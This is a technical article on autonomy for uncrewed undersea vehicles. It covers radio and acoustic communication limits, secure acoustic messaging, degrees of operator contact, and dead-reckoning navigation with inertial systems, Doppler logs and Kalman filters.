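# Decision-making autonomy for undersea vehicles without communication or satellite navigation

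## Undersea vehicles and the decisions they make alone

An uncrewed undersea vehicle (UUV) is a self-propelled submersible with nobody aboard and no tether. Ocean scientists usually call the same machine an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV). The lack of a tether sets it apart from a remotely operated vehicle, which gets its power and steering commands from a ship through a cable. Survey companies use UUVs to inspect pipelines, scientists use them to measure temperature, salinity and currents, and navies use them to look for mines and gather intelligence.

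Sea water blocks satellite navigation signals and almost all radio. Once a UUV dives, it has to estimate its own position, and if a sensor fails or a current is stronger than forecast, nobody ashore can help until contact resumes. This hardly matters on a dive of a few hours, but before a dive of several weeks, the UUV's operators have to choose which decisions to make in advance and which to leave to the vehicle.

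### The main classes

Buoyancy gliders are the slowest UUVs and stay out the longest. A glider sinks or rises by changing its volume while its mass stays constant, and its wings turn part of that vertical motion into forward motion along a sawtooth path. One example is Redwing, a Slocum Sentinel glider from the American manufacturer Teledyne. It is about 2.6 m long, weighs 171 kg, travels at around 1 knot (0.5 m/s), carries 23 kWh of electrical energy and is designed to operate for a year or two, according to WorkBoat's *US researchers launch historic first circumnavigation with autonomous vehicle*. It surfaces every 8 to 12 hours to exchange data by satellite. Redwing set out in October 2025 to circle the globe. According to Rutgers University's *Redwing recovery*, it surfaced unexpectedly on 16 January 2026, probably after a large animal had damaged its buoyancy system, and could not dive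 again. It drifted for four months before a passing research yacht picked it up.

Long-range science vehicles have propellers, so they can hold a constant depth and make headway against currents that would carry a glider away. *Autosub Long Range 1500* (Phillips, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one built by the UK's National Oceanography Centre. It is 3.6 m long, weighs 750 kg dry, cruises at 0.45 to 0.9 m/s and has room for 95 kWh of lithium cells. In May and June 2022 it travelled about 2,000 km from Plymouth to the edge of the continental shelf and back in five weeks, without a support ship, using about half the energy on board. Autosub6000, an older and faster vehicle from the same centre, can travel 180 km in 36 hours.

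Speed accounts for much of that difference. Phillips and colleagues divide a vehicle's power use into a "hotel load" P_H for computers and sensors, which does not depend on speed, propulsion power, which rises with the cube of speed U, and a term for holding depth against buoyancy. Without the buoyancy term, the energy needed per metre is P_H/U + kU², where k is a constant for the hull and propeller. Slowing down reduces drag but gives the electronics more time to draw power over each metre. Energy use per metre is lowest when propulsion takes half as much power as the hotel load, so the most efficient speed is lower for vehicles whose electronics use less power.

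Larger vehicles carry enough energy to go faster. In *Defining autonomous operations*, the Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg claims that its HUGIN Endurance can run for up to 16 days and 2,200 km without surfacing, which implies an average speed of 1.6 m/s. Extra-large UUVs are bigger still, leave from a pier and carry large payloads over long distances. The US Navy's example is the Boeing Orca, which is about five years late. China paraded two, the HSU100 and the AJX002, in September 2025, but an analyst quoted in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) sees no way to tell whether they are operational. Extra-large vehicles are too expensive for ocean science, so most published measurements of navigation and faults come from smaller research vehicles. The debate about authority is mostly about naval vehicles.

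### Why radio fails under water, and why surfacing may not help

Salt makes sea water a conductor. A radio wave entering it drives electric currents, and these turn the wave's energy into heat. The usual measure of the loss is the penetration depth δ, at which the field has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%, of its strength just below the surface. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) sets out the formula in *Electrical characteristics of the surface of the Earth* (2021):

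δ = (λ / 2π) · √( 2 / ( √(ε′² + ε″²) − ε′ ) )

Here λ is the wavelength in air, ε′ describes how much electrical energy the water stores and ε″ how much it absorbs. For sea water at 20 °C and a frequency of 1 GHz, λ is 0.30 m, and the ITU model gives ε′ of roughly 72 and ε″ of roughly 89. The penetration depth is then about one centimetre. *Cellular Communications in Ocean Waves for Maritime Internet of Things* (Huo, Dong and Beatty, 2020) reports the same value. Navigation satellites transmit at slightly higher frequencies, where the depth is smaller.

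Ten centimetres of water is therefore ten penetration depths, which cuts the field by a factor of about 22,000, a loss of 87 decibels. Huo and colleagues also quote a loss of a little over 34 decibels for the same thickness and frequency, which is inconsistent with their own penetration depth. Satellite signals arrive so weak that either loss would end reception.

Lower frequencies reach deeper, but well below 1 GHz, where the absorption term dominates, the penetration depth δ grows only as 1/√f, so going ten times deeper takes a frequency a hundred times lower. At 20 kHz, in the very-low-frequency band that navies use to reach submarines, the formula gives about 1.6 m. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Introduction to HF and Lower Frequencies* puts the working depth of this band at several metres, while *Vigil finale* (2021), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a few tens of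 metres. Both are plausible, because a receiver can pick up a powerful shore station through several penetration depths.

Extremely low frequency radio waves reach hundreds of metres underwater. The US Navy used them until 2004 to send short coded messages from miles of cable in Wisconsin and Michigan to submarines that trailed long antenna wires. Submarines could not reply at these frequencies because the transmitting antennas were far too big for any vessel. Sound carries much further through water than radio does, but an acoustic link is slow and others can overhear it.

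Most vehicles in open water surface to get a satellite fix and new orders. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (Darvariu, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes gliders that surface every few hours and float for 5 to 10 minutes while they exchange data and instructions by satellite. A vehicle under an ice shelf cannot surface. In covert work, surfacing exposes the vehicle to radar and to anyone watching (*A Beacon Based Solution for Autonomous UUVs GNSS-Denied Stealthy Navigation*, 2026).

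The deeper a vehicle is, the more time and energy it needs to surface and dive again. During its profiling dives, the Autosub kept its nose no more than 15 degrees down so that its downward sonar could still measure the distance to the seabed. At that angle and a speed of 0.77 m/s, it descends at 0.2 m/s, so returning to 1,000 m takes nearly an hour and a half. Phillips and colleagues also count time at the surface among the riskier parts of any deployment, because waves can break the steering gear, and they planned surfacing points well away from shipping lanes.

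### The loop on board

*A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha et al., 2026) defines a UUV's autonomy as its capability to perceive, decide and act without continuous human intervention. Estimation is a separate step between perceiving and deciding, because a submerged vehicle has no sensor that directly measures its latitude and longitude.

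The Autosub measures depth with a pressure sensor, heading with a compass and speed over the seabed with a Doppler sonar. A program called the localiser combines these measurements into an estimate of position, orientation and velocity. A supervisory program then checks the health reports from each device and selects the next manoeuvre, such as going to a waypoint or loitering at a set depth. Controllers turn that manoeuvre into propeller power and angles for the rudder and stern planes, and the cycle repeats with new sensor readings. An error in the localiser's estimate carries through the later steps, so a vehicle with a bad compass will go to the wrong place even if its steering works perfectly.

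*Making AUVs Truly Autonomous* (Hagen, Hegrenæs and colleagues, 2009) describes a common arrangement in which the loop runs in three layers at once, each at a different speed. A reactive layer works in milliseconds and handles tasks such as avoiding collisions. An executive layer puts tasks in order on a cycle of about a second, and a deliberative layer takes minutes to plan. Reactive control is quick but responds only to current sensor readings. Planning can take in the whole mission, but it depends on a model of the surroundings that is hard to keep accurate under water.

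### Degrees of autonomy

Two vehicles can run the same loop but differ greatly in how much they decide for themselves. A pre-programmed vehicle follows a plan that people have written out in full. Kongsberg (2017) describes this as an elaborate "if – then" decision tree, in which the trigger for every action is set in advance, including the decision to abort. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) found that naval vehicles of that time could carry out predetermined missions but could not adapt. A few years later, Hagen and colleagues said much the same of the vast majority of AUVs.

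A vehicle that adapts within rules has a fixed goal but some freedom in how it reaches it. It might map an area in parallel lines and, at each turn, adjust the spacing to how much seabed its sonar covered. Phillips and colleagues cite a small Tethys-class vehicle that followed a moving boundary between fresher and saltier water for five days, which it could not have done on a route planned beforehand. There is no clear distinction between this and pre-programming, since an if–then tree with enough branches resembles adaptation.

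A vehicle has more autonomy when it can choose among goals. People give it several objectives, each with a rank or value, and it may sacrifice one to achieve another. If its battery is running low, for instance, it might skip the last survey lines to photograph a wreck. Hagen and colleagues describe a system of roughly this type, then under development for HUGIN, that would generate its own plan from overall objectives, constraints and prior knowledge of the area. People still write the objectives, but they can't see in advance how the vehicle will trade them off in a situation nobody foresaw.

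Vehicles are also sometimes called "autonomous" when their decisions are made elsewhere. Darvariu and colleagues report two North Sea glider campaigns, totaling about three months and 1,000 km, which they call the longest fully autonomous ones in the literature. Software replaced the human pilots, but its instructions reached the gliders by satellite each time they surfaced. A vehicle that stays underwater for a month has to operate without communication as well as without human pilots.

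### Energy, navigation and decision

Hagen and colleagues, of Kongsberg and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, divide the autonomy of an AUV into three parts. *Energy autonomy* means reliable power sources and low consumption. *Navigation autonomy* means precise positioning with little or no growth in error over long periods. *Decision autonomy* is the ability to sense, interpret and act upon unforeseen changes in the environment or the vehicle. They divide decision autonomy into handling internal malfunctions ("sustainability") and handling external events ("adaptivity"). Sustainability is especially important on long missions, because the chance that some subsystem fails rises with every day at sea.

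The three parts constrain one another. If the vehicle's position is uncertain by a kilometre, its planner has to leave at least that much clearance around every obstacle, and fine detail in the route becomes useless. The route also affects how well the navigation sensors work, and a detour to get a position fix uses energy. Hagen and colleagues therefore argue for developing all three in balance, which seems right. However, their scheme is a designer's checklist and doesn't cover what a vehicle should be permitted to do, and its owners may have good reason to forbid something it is able to do.

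### A 30-day mission

A hypothetical mission illustrates the scale of these demands. A propeller-driven vehicle leaves port with an accurate satellite fix and travels 700 km to a survey area. It runs 600 km of parallel lines over the seabed, then travels 700 km back to a recovery point. The 2,000 km trip takes 30 days, and the vehicle stays submerged throughout, with no scheduled messages in either direction. Its average speed over the ground is 0.77 m/s (1.5 knots), or about 67 km a day. Each transit takes ten and a half days, and the survey takes nine.

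The Autosub trial suggests that energy need not be the obstacle. Autosub covered a similar distance on about half its energy, or at most about 48 kWh. The trip took a few days more than 30, but the larger difference is that Autosub surfaced about once a day and its pilots divided the voyage into 54 separate missions, while the imaginary vehicle gets one set of instructions.

Its schedule also has less slack than the average speed suggests. South-west of England, the Autosub met tidal currents of up to 0.35 m/s. Tides reverse and largely cancel out over a day, but a steady head-on ocean current of that strength would cut progress from 0.77 to 0.42 m/s. To stay on schedule, the vehicle would need to travel at 1.12 m/s through the water, which takes about three times the propulsion power and is above the Autosub's range of cruising speeds. Without communication, the vehicle has to decide by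 itself whether to spend the energy, drop some survey lines or arrive late.

The decisions on such a mission fall into three kinds, according to who bears the consequences of a mistake. The Autosub's voyage included an example of each, and in every case people in Southampton made the decision via the satellite link.

**Running the vehicle** covers decisions about speed and depth, which sensors to trust, and when to restart a faulty unit. A mistake here mainly endangers the vehicle. The Autosub once surfaced near the start of a leg that should have taken it about 90 km south. The staff suspected a failed compass calibration, confirmed it with a short test dive and rebooted the vehicle remotely.

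**Changing the mission** covers dropping or reordering tasks, using reserves and turning back. The owner loses results when the mission changes. At the edge of the continental shelf, false readings of the distance to the seabed repeatedly forced the Autosub to the surface. The staff abandoned the planned route into deep water and sent the vehicle down an underwater spur, where it could stay close enough to the bottom for its sonar to work properly.

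**Acting on other people or vessels** covers crossing a fishing ground, surfacing near ships, entering another state's waters, following a vessel and, at the extreme, using a weapon. In a mild example, the staff moved some of the Autosub's work 5 km west because a research ship was recovering the remains of a buoy.

Some decisions belong to more than one kind. An emergency ascent protects the vehicle but may bring it up under a ferry. For covert missions, Hagen and colleagues suggest that the vehicle sink to the seabed and await recovery, which could leave an obstacle on a trawling ground. It makes sense to class both as acts on other people, since the ferry's passengers and the trawler's crew had no say in the plan.

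## What can be sent to and from a submerged vehicle

The Autosub's staff could make those decisions because the vehicle surfaced about once a day to reach a satellite. Under water, sound is the only practical way to send a message further than about 100 m, apart from low-frequency radio broadcasts from shore. A UUV communicates through an acoustic modem, which turns bits into tones or pulses and back.

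### How sound carries a message

Sound travels through sea water at about 1,500 m/s, roughly 200,000 times slower than radio through air. An acoustic message to a vehicle 30 km away takes about 20 seconds to arrive, and a better modem cannot shorten that delay.

The signal weakens on the way because it spreads out and because the water absorbs some of its energy as heat. Lucani, Médard and Stojanovic (2009), in *Capacity Scaling Laws for Underwater Networks*, model both effects together. In decibels, their formula becomes:

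loss = 10k · log₁₀(l / l₀) + α(f) · l

Here l is the distance, l₀ is a reference distance (usually 1 m), and α(f) is the absorption per kilometre at frequency f. The factor k is 2 if the sound spreads as a sphere and 1 if the surface and seabed confine it to a widening cylinder. *Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2008) gives 1.5 as a practical value for k and takes α from Thorp's formula, a fit to measurements. The formula gives about 0.07 dB/km at 1 kHz, 1.2 at 10 kHz and 34 at 100 kHz. Over 30 km, spreading weakens the signal by 67 dB at any frequency. Absorption adds 2 dB at 1 kHz and 36 dB at 10 kHz, but over 1,000 dB at 100 kHz, which no transmitter could overcome.

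Echoes also distort the signal. Sound reaches the receiver both directly and by reflecting off the surface and the seabed, so late copies of each symbol (the smallest unit of the signal, usually one or two bits) overlap with the symbols that follow. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (Li, Chitre and colleagues, 2026) collects channels measured at sea. In one recording off Rhode Island, over 3 to 7 km, the strong echoes arrived within about 7 milliseconds and the weak ones within 17. At roughly 4,900 symbols a second, the echoes of each symbol overlapped with the next 34 or more. The channels that *E2E-WAVE* (2026) uses to test video transmission have echoes lasting 100 to 130 milliseconds. A modem can estimate the pattern of echoes and correct for it, or wait for the echoes to die away, which lowers the data rate.

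Motion stretches or squeezes the signal, an effect called Doppler shift. The ship towing the transmitter off Rhode Island moved at 1.4 m/s, about 0.09% of the speed of sound. At that speed, the end of a one-minute transmission arrives 56 milliseconds early or late, a shift of more than 270 symbols, so the receiver has to track the drift while it decodes.

Sound also bends towards water in which it travels more slowly. Temperature, salinity and pressure all change its speed, so one layer may trap sound while almost none reaches another. *Acoustic Communications and Navigation for Mobile Under-Ice Sensors* (Freitag, 2017) describes how Freitag's team at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution hung 900 Hz sound sources 100 m below drifting Arctic buoys to send positions and short commands to gliders. The team had planned for ranges of about 100 km, but the buoys typically picked up one another's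 signals at 200 to 300 km, and sometimes at 400 to 500 km, because a layer between 50 and 250 m down acted as a duct.

The gliders did much worse because they spent most of their time outside the duct. Even within 100 km, those that detected a buoy's signals typically decoded its position only half the time. Between 100 and 300 km, most of the signals they detected in the top 200 m gave good positions. So whether an order arrives can depend on the vehicle's depth at that moment, which the sender may not know.

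### Range against data rate

Long range requires low frequencies, which leave less bandwidth (the width of the frequency band in use) for data. *On the Relationship between Transmission Power and Capacity* (2008) explains that the useful bandwidth also depends on distance. Noise from ships, waves and turbulence limits how low a frequency a modem can use effectively.

Data rate falls as range increases. The German manufacturer EvoLogics lists maximums of 62.5 kbit/s over 300 m for its *S2C M HS* modem and 6.9 kbit/s over 8 km for its *S2C R 7/17*, which is about a ninth of the data rate at 27 times the range. Its *S2C M 48/78* and *S2C R 18/34 USBL* fall in between. These are the seller's figures, but the sea trial in *The Design and Data Analysis of an Underwater Seismic Wave System* came close to the long-range one, with 6 kbit/s at up to 10 km. Beyond that the rate falls steeply. Li and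 Zheng, in *Experimental Evaluation of JANUS Fast Modes in Very High Acoustic Frequency Bands*, cite a field experiment that reached 200 bit/s at 33 km.

| Frequency | Range | Data rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120–180 kHz | 0.3 km | 62.5 kbit/s | Maker's maximum, EvoLogics |
| 48–78 kHz | 1 km | 31.2 kbit/s | Maker's maximum, EvoLogics |
| 18–34 kHz | 3.5 km | 13.9 kbit/s | Maker's maximum, EvoLogics |
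| 7–17 kHz | 8 km | 6.9 kbit/s | Maker's maximum, EvoLogics |
| 9–15 kHz | 10 km | 6 kbit/s | Sea trial, *The Design and Data Analysis of an Underwater Seismic Wave System* |
| 0.3–0.4 kHz | 33 km | 200 bit/s | Field experiment cited by Li and Zheng |
| 0.9 kHz | 200–300 km | about 1 bit/s | Arctic buoys, from message length and duration, Freitag |

Suppose an operator 30 km from a UUV asks for a picture of an object on the seabed over a 100 bit/s link. That rate is realistic, since *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives tens to hundreds of bits per second for links of this length. The signal takes 20 seconds to travel each way, and sending a small 10-kilobyte image (80,000 bits) adds 800 seconds. The whole exchange lasts 14 minutes, during which a vehicle cruising at 0.77 m/s travels about 650 m.

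In practice, sending the picture would take longer. Acoustic modems generally can't receive while they transmit, so a vehicle that sent the picture without a break couldn't receive an order to stop. Sending it in ten parts and waiting for a reply after each adds nearly seven minutes. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026), which also run at 100 bit/s, need about 5 seconds more between transmissions. Energy is a minor concern by comparison, because a 100 W transmitter would use 22 watt-hours to send the picture and the Autosub can carry 95,000.

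### JANUS, the common standard

Modems from different makers usually can't communicate with one another. NATO adopted the JANUS standard in March 2017 to make this possible. NATO's research centre in La Spezia, Italy, developed it for both civilian and military equipment. JANUS is deliberately simple, and two devices can use it to make contact and then switch to a faster method that both support.

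*Towards Secure and Interoperable Underwater Acoustic Communications* (Hamilton, Barnett and colleagues, 2022) describes the JANUS signal. A basic packet has 64 bits. At most 34 are available to the user, and the rest identify the message type and help the receiver detect errors. An error-correcting code expands the 64 bits into 144 short tones, which hop among frequencies between 9.44 and 13.6 kHz so that echoes of one tone rarely interfere with the next. The packet lasts about 1.1 seconds, including its opening sequence. The nominal rate is 80 bit/s, and the sender can attach a longer message at the same rate.

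The JANUS standard transmits data very slowly for its range, which *Authentication of Underwater Assets* (Téglásy, Wengle and colleagues, 2022) puts at about 10 km, but it still works in noisy water full of echoes. It has no built-in acknowledgement, so an operator who sends "return to base" needs another way to learn whether the vehicle received the order.

### Ways around the acoustic link

Very low frequency radio lets a shore station reach a submerged vehicle thousands of kilometres away, but the vehicle cannot reply the same way because no UUV could carry a large enough transmitting antenna. The band is too narrow for voice, so stations send short coded messages. At 20 kHz, where the penetration depth is 1.6 m, the signal is 54 dB weaker at 10 m than just below the surface, and 109 dB weaker at 20 m. A deep vehicle would have to come up at agreed times or trail an antenna near the surface.

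A vehicle at the surface can send and receive data by satellite, and the link is fast enough to deliver a new mission plan. But Arctic ice can prevent a vehicle from surfacing, even in summer, according to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Communicating Under Sea Ice*.

A vehicle can also release an expendable buoy. Submarines already use small ones that float up, transmit a recorded message by radio and sink. One model works from depths down to 150 m and can delay its message by up to 99 hours, by which time a UUV moving at 0.77 m/s could be 270 km away. But the buoy can't relay a reply, and each one takes up space on board.

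A relay lets people communicate with a vehicle while it stays submerged. In *An Acoustic Underwater Glider for the Real-Time Transmission of Observation Data*, a control centre ashore sent requests by satellite to a wave-powered surface glider in the South China Sea. The surface glider forwarded them acoustically to a second glider, which dived as deep as 850 m, and sent the second glider's status reports back to shore. Marine Technology News' *Comms and Control* (2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration, led by the University of Plymouth, in which an uncrewed surface vessel tracked and controlled a small UUV while visitors ashore watched live feeds. But a relay has to stay within acoustic range, and its presence on the surface reveals a covert vehicle's approximate location.

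Light is much faster than sound but fades over a much shorter distance. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), optical systems work efficiently for only about 50 m. Téglásy and colleagues mention a commercial modem with a claimed rate of 1 Mbit/s at up to 15 m in sea water. At that rate, it could send the 10-kilobyte picture in less than a tenth of a second, but only to a receiver almost alongside.

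### Being heard

An acoustic transmission can reveal that a vehicle is present, and sometimes where it is, even if the listener can't read the message. Strachan's *Chirps, Clicks, and Neural Nets* surveys ways to hide transmissions: short irregular bursts, narrow beams, low power, and signals that imitate whales or snapping shrimp. Another method is to spread the signal's energy over a wide band, which makes it hard to distinguish from background noise without knowing the code.

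All of these have drawbacks. In a fixed band, spreading each bit a hundredfold cuts the data rate by a factor of about 100 and gives the intended receiver a 20 dB advantage. The vehicle usually won't know if a hostile listener is nearby. If one is 1 km from the vehicle and the intended receiver is 30 km away, the same formula as before shows that the listener gets a signal 24 dB stronger at 1 kHz, which more than cancels the advantage.

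Listeners can also be above the water, because sound from below makes the sea surface vibrate and a radar overhead can pick up the vibration. *Empirical characterization of the Translational acoustic-RF communication channel* (2026) studies this kind of link through the surface and cites two papers on eavesdropping from the air.

Receiving a message does not reveal the vehicle, so a covert vehicle can accept orders more safely than it can report. Its operators may therefore have to base their orders on old information. *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems* (2026) makes the related point that a message may not be worth sending even when the link works.

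### Jamming and false orders

A jammer doesn't need special hardware. In *A Game-Theoretic and Experimental Analysis of Energy-Depleting Underwater Jamming Attacks* (2019), researchers on Lake Garda used a commercial modem to jam two others of the same model. They had to switch off the transmitting modem's receiver, because otherwise the modem would have been too busy receiving the jammer's signals to transmit. An attacker might stop an ordinary modem from transmitting in the same way.

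False orders are more dangerous, since a vehicle that obeys one may surface where an attacker can capture it. Téglásy and colleagues found that underwater links generally lack both encryption and authentication (a check that the message comes from who it claims to). Casari et al. (2023) warn that a shared public format, such as JANUS, may make attacks more likely. Encryption alone isn't enough, because an attacker can record a genuine "surface now" order and replay it a week later without being able to read it. The vehicle also has to check that the order is new.

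On land, engineers secure messages by adding data to each one, but a basic JANUS packet has only 34 bits to spare, and AES, a standard encryption method, works on blocks of 128 bits. In trials off Portugal in September 2021, Hamilton and colleagues used AES for longer JANUS messages. They loaded the secret key and most of the other security data onto every device beforehand, so the only security data they had to send with each message were a 16-bit label, which included a message counter, and a 32-bit authentication tag. Radio networks would normally use a tag of at least 96 bits. A shorter tag is easier to guess, but the slow channel limits how quickly an attacker can try. At one guess a second, trying every 32-bit tag would take 136 years.

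Two British government bodies developed Venilia for the basic packet. It reserves 8 bits for the message, enough to choose one of 256 messages agreed in advance, and uses the rest for addresses and checks. This is efficient, but people have to decide before departure which orders they might want to give. The error check is only 5 bits long, so it would let through about one random forgery in 32, although the forgery would also have to decrypt to valid addresses.

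Téglásy and colleagues object that Venilia uses one key for every device and has no way to renew it, so whoever captures one vehicle could command the whole fleet. In their own scheme, a device sends an encrypted timestamp, and the receiver rejects any timestamp that is too old or has already been used. The receiver then replies with its own timestamp so that each side can check the other. The timestamps fill the space for user data in both packets, so the order has to be sent separately afterward. Both devices also need accurate clocks, which is difficult for a vehicle that has been submerged for weeks.

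A different approach treats the pattern of echoes as a fingerprint of the sender's position. *Cooperative Authentication in Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2018) compares the signals picked up by several trusted receivers, since an impostor can rarely imitate the right pattern at all of them. *Authentication by Location Tracking in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2024) notes that authentication is harder when the sender is moving. The approach could suit a fixed network around an oil field, but a lone UUV far from port has no trusted receivers nearby to compare signals with.

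Phorcys, a newer British-led protocol, uses a preloaded key to authenticate messages and make the signal look like noise to outsiders. Popoto Modem's *About Phorcys* documents a commercial implementation. None of these methods works against a loud enough jammer, so a vehicle may miss a genuine order even if it can reject every false one.

### Four degrees of contact

How much people can correct depends on how soon they learn of a problem and how soon their response takes effect. This section separates four cases, though the boundaries between them are a matter of judgement.

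Under *live control*, the operator's response reaches the vehicle while the action is still under way. Without a cable, this works only at short range, because sound takes 1.3 seconds to travel 1 km and back. An operator can stop the vehicle short of a pipeline or cancel a single manoeuvre. The operator's view is poor, however, because a 10-kilobyte still image takes 2.6 seconds to send even at 31 kbit/s.

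*Delayed supervision* covers the 30 km example, where an answer arrives 40 seconds or more after the question. People can change the vehicle's goals, call it back, or approve a step that can wait, but they can't prevent a collision with something 15 m ahead. Rahmati, Arjula and Pompili (2019), in *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles*, tested a version of this in New Jersey waters. A person sends high-level commands, and the vehicle and the control centre each predict what the other will do, transmitting only when something unpredictable happens. This greatly reduces the data sent, but when no messages arrive, it may be unclear whether the mission is going to plan or the link has failed.

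With *occasional contact*, people can correct the vehicle's plan but not its actions as they happen. The Autosub's pilots could diagnose a bad compass and choose a new route, but only after the vehicle had surfaced. At 0.77 m/s, a vehicle that reports every 12 hours can travel 33 km on a mistaken instruction before anyone finds out. If contact is one-way, as with very low frequency radio, people can still send a recall or a new destination, but they don't know what the vehicle has encountered or whether it has carried out the instruction.

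With *no contact*, operators can correct only for problems they anticipated before departure. If the operators of the 30-day mission notice on day two that they entered the wrong survey boundary, the vehicle will still survey the wrong area unless a ship manages to find and stop it.

A vehicle can also move from one case to another without warning. It may leave a sound duct, pass under ice or come within range of a jammer, and its operators may not notice for hours. Its instructions must therefore be adequate for the least contact it might have, and cover what to do when an expected message doesn't arrive.

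## Dead reckoning and the growth of position error

A vehicle that receives no messages can still follow the instructions it left with, provided it knows where it is. Between satellite fixes, it relies on dead reckoning, adding its measured motion to a known starting position. Any measurement error stays in the position estimate until the vehicle gets an external fix.

Randeni's MIT lecture slides, *2.S01 Day 06 Underwater navigation*, describe the basic steps. The vehicle fixes its position by satellite at the surface. Once submerged, it measures its velocity along its own axes, uses its heading and tilt to convert this into velocity north and east, and adds up that velocity over time to estimate its position. A cheap vehicle may have to infer its speed from its propeller commands. *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* (Zhou, Gezer and colleagues, 2026)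 reports that the vehicle's position estimate can then drift by up to several kilometres an hour. More expensive vehicles carry an inertial navigation system and a Doppler velocity log.

### From gyroscopes and accelerometers to position

An inertial navigation system needs no outside signal. Three gyroscopes measure how fast the vehicle is turning about each of its axes, and three accelerometers measure the force on a small mass along each axis. Many times a second, a computer does the following:

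1. It adds up the turning rates, after subtracting the Earth's own rotation, to update heading, pitch and roll.
2. It uses those angles to convert the accelerometer readings from the vehicle's axes to north, east and down.
3. It removes the effect of gravity, which an accelerometer cannot tell apart from acceleration.
4. It adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, and velocity over time to get position.

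The system also needs its starting pitch, roll and heading. Gravity gives pitch and roll, but heading is harder to find. A stationary system can find north from the direction of the Earth's rotation, but the Earth turns at only 15 degrees an hour, and only the horizontal part of that rotation points north. At a latitude of 50 degrees, that part is 9.7 degrees an hour, so an east-pointing gyroscope that is wrong by 0.01 degrees an hour causes a heading error of about 0.06 degrees. At 80 degrees north, the same gyroscope causes an error of 0.22 degrees.

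### How inertial errors grow

A constant accelerometer error b produces a velocity error of bt and a position error of ½bt² after time t. A US Air Force course text, USAFA ECE's *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, gives the example of a 0.02 m/s² error, which produces a position error of 36 m after one minute. A much better accelerometer, with an error of 0.0005 m/s², would produce a position error of 90 m after ten minutes and, by the same formula, 3.2 km after an hour.

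The actual error after an hour is much smaller because the Earth is round. If the calculated position is wrong by a distance δx, the calculated direction of "down" is wrong by an angle δx/R, where R is the Earth's radius. The computer then removes gravity in a slightly wrong direction. This leaves a false horizontal acceleration of about g·δx/R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and it acts against the original error:

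d²(δx)/dt² = b − (g/R) · δx

A weight on a spring obeys the same equation when something pushes it steadily. If the position error starts at zero, the solution is:

δx = (bR/g) · (1 − cos ωt), with ω = √(g/R)

In the first few minutes, the position error is almost exactly ½bt². After that, it swings between zero and 2bR/g, which is about 650 m for the better accelerometer. Each swing, called a Schuler oscillation, takes 84.4 minutes. USAFA ECE recommends testing an unaided system for at least 85 minutes, because the drift rate measured in a shorter test depends on where in the swing the test stopped.

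A gyroscope error keeps tilting the calculated "down" at a steady rate, and the Schuler oscillation does not limit the resulting drift. An error of 0.01 degrees an hour moves the calculated position by about 0.01 degrees of arc along the Earth's surface each hour, or 0.6 nautical miles (1.1 km). Hydro International's *INS and DVL for Out-of-Straightness Surveying* gives the same drift rate for the PHINS, a survey-grade inertial system, when it runs without other sensors. A day at that rate would add 27 km, although over long periods the Earth's rotation cancels part of the drift. Quantum sensors may one day reduce these errors, but the remaining errors would still accumulate.

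Height errors are worse, because in a purely inertial system they feed back into the calculation and grow exponentially, as the textbook *Global Positioning Systems, Inertial Navigation, and Integration* notes. This hardly matters under water, where a pressure sensor measures depth directly.

### Measuring speed over the seabed

A Doppler velocity log (DVL) sends four slanting beams of sound to the seabed and measures the frequency shift of each echo. The shift is 2fu/c, where f is the transmitted frequency, u is the vehicle's speed along the beam and c is the speed of sound. For a 600 kHz log with beams tilted 30 degrees from the vertical, a vehicle moving at 0.77 m/s produces a shift of about 310 Hz in a forward-pointing beam.

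Three beams are enough to calculate velocity in three dimensions, and the fourth is a spare. Steep rolls, uneven seabed and passing animals can make the log lose some of its echoes. Damari, Yampolsky and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation*, describe two ways to combine the log with an inertial system. In *loose coupling*, the log calculates a velocity first, so it contributes nothing when it has fewer than three beams. In *tight coupling*, the navigation program uses each beam separately, so even one or two beams slow the drift.

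With a Doppler velocity log (DVL), the velocity error stops growing, and the position error grows roughly in proportion to distance or time. The position error comes mainly from steady faults, such as a log that reads slightly too fast or is slightly misaligned. In a conventional log, for example, assuming a sound speed of 1,500 m/s when the true value is 1,498.5 m/s makes every speed reading 0.1% too high.

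Random errors matter less on a long mission because they partly cancel, so the position error they cause grows only with the square root of time. *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026) simulates a motionless vehicle for three hours. The vehicle's calculated position drifted by 0.21 m an hour when the log had purely random errors, and by 0.56 m an hour, in a consistent direction, when the log had a slowly changing bias. The error would grow far faster for a real vehicle under way, because scale and heading errors only have an effect when the vehicle is moving.

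### How a Kalman filter combines them

The inertial system updates quickly and smoothly but drifts. The log is noisier and gives only a few readings a second, but its velocity error does not build up. Most vehicles combine the two with a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts a value and then corrects it. For a single quantity, such as forward speed, USAFA ECE's *Block 4 — Scalar Kalman Filter* gives the following equations.

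Predict:

x⁻ₖ₊₁ = F · x⁺ₖ

P⁻ₖ₊₁ = F² · P⁺ₖ + Q

Update:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

x⁺ = x⁻ + K · (z − x⁻)

P⁺ = (1 − K) · P⁻

Here x is the estimated speed and P is its variance, a measure of its uncertainty. Minus and plus signs mark values before and after the new measurement, and k counts the time steps. F describes how the speed should change from one step to the next, and Q is the uncertainty each prediction adds. The new measurement is z, and R is its variance (no longer the Earth's radius). The gain K, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement.

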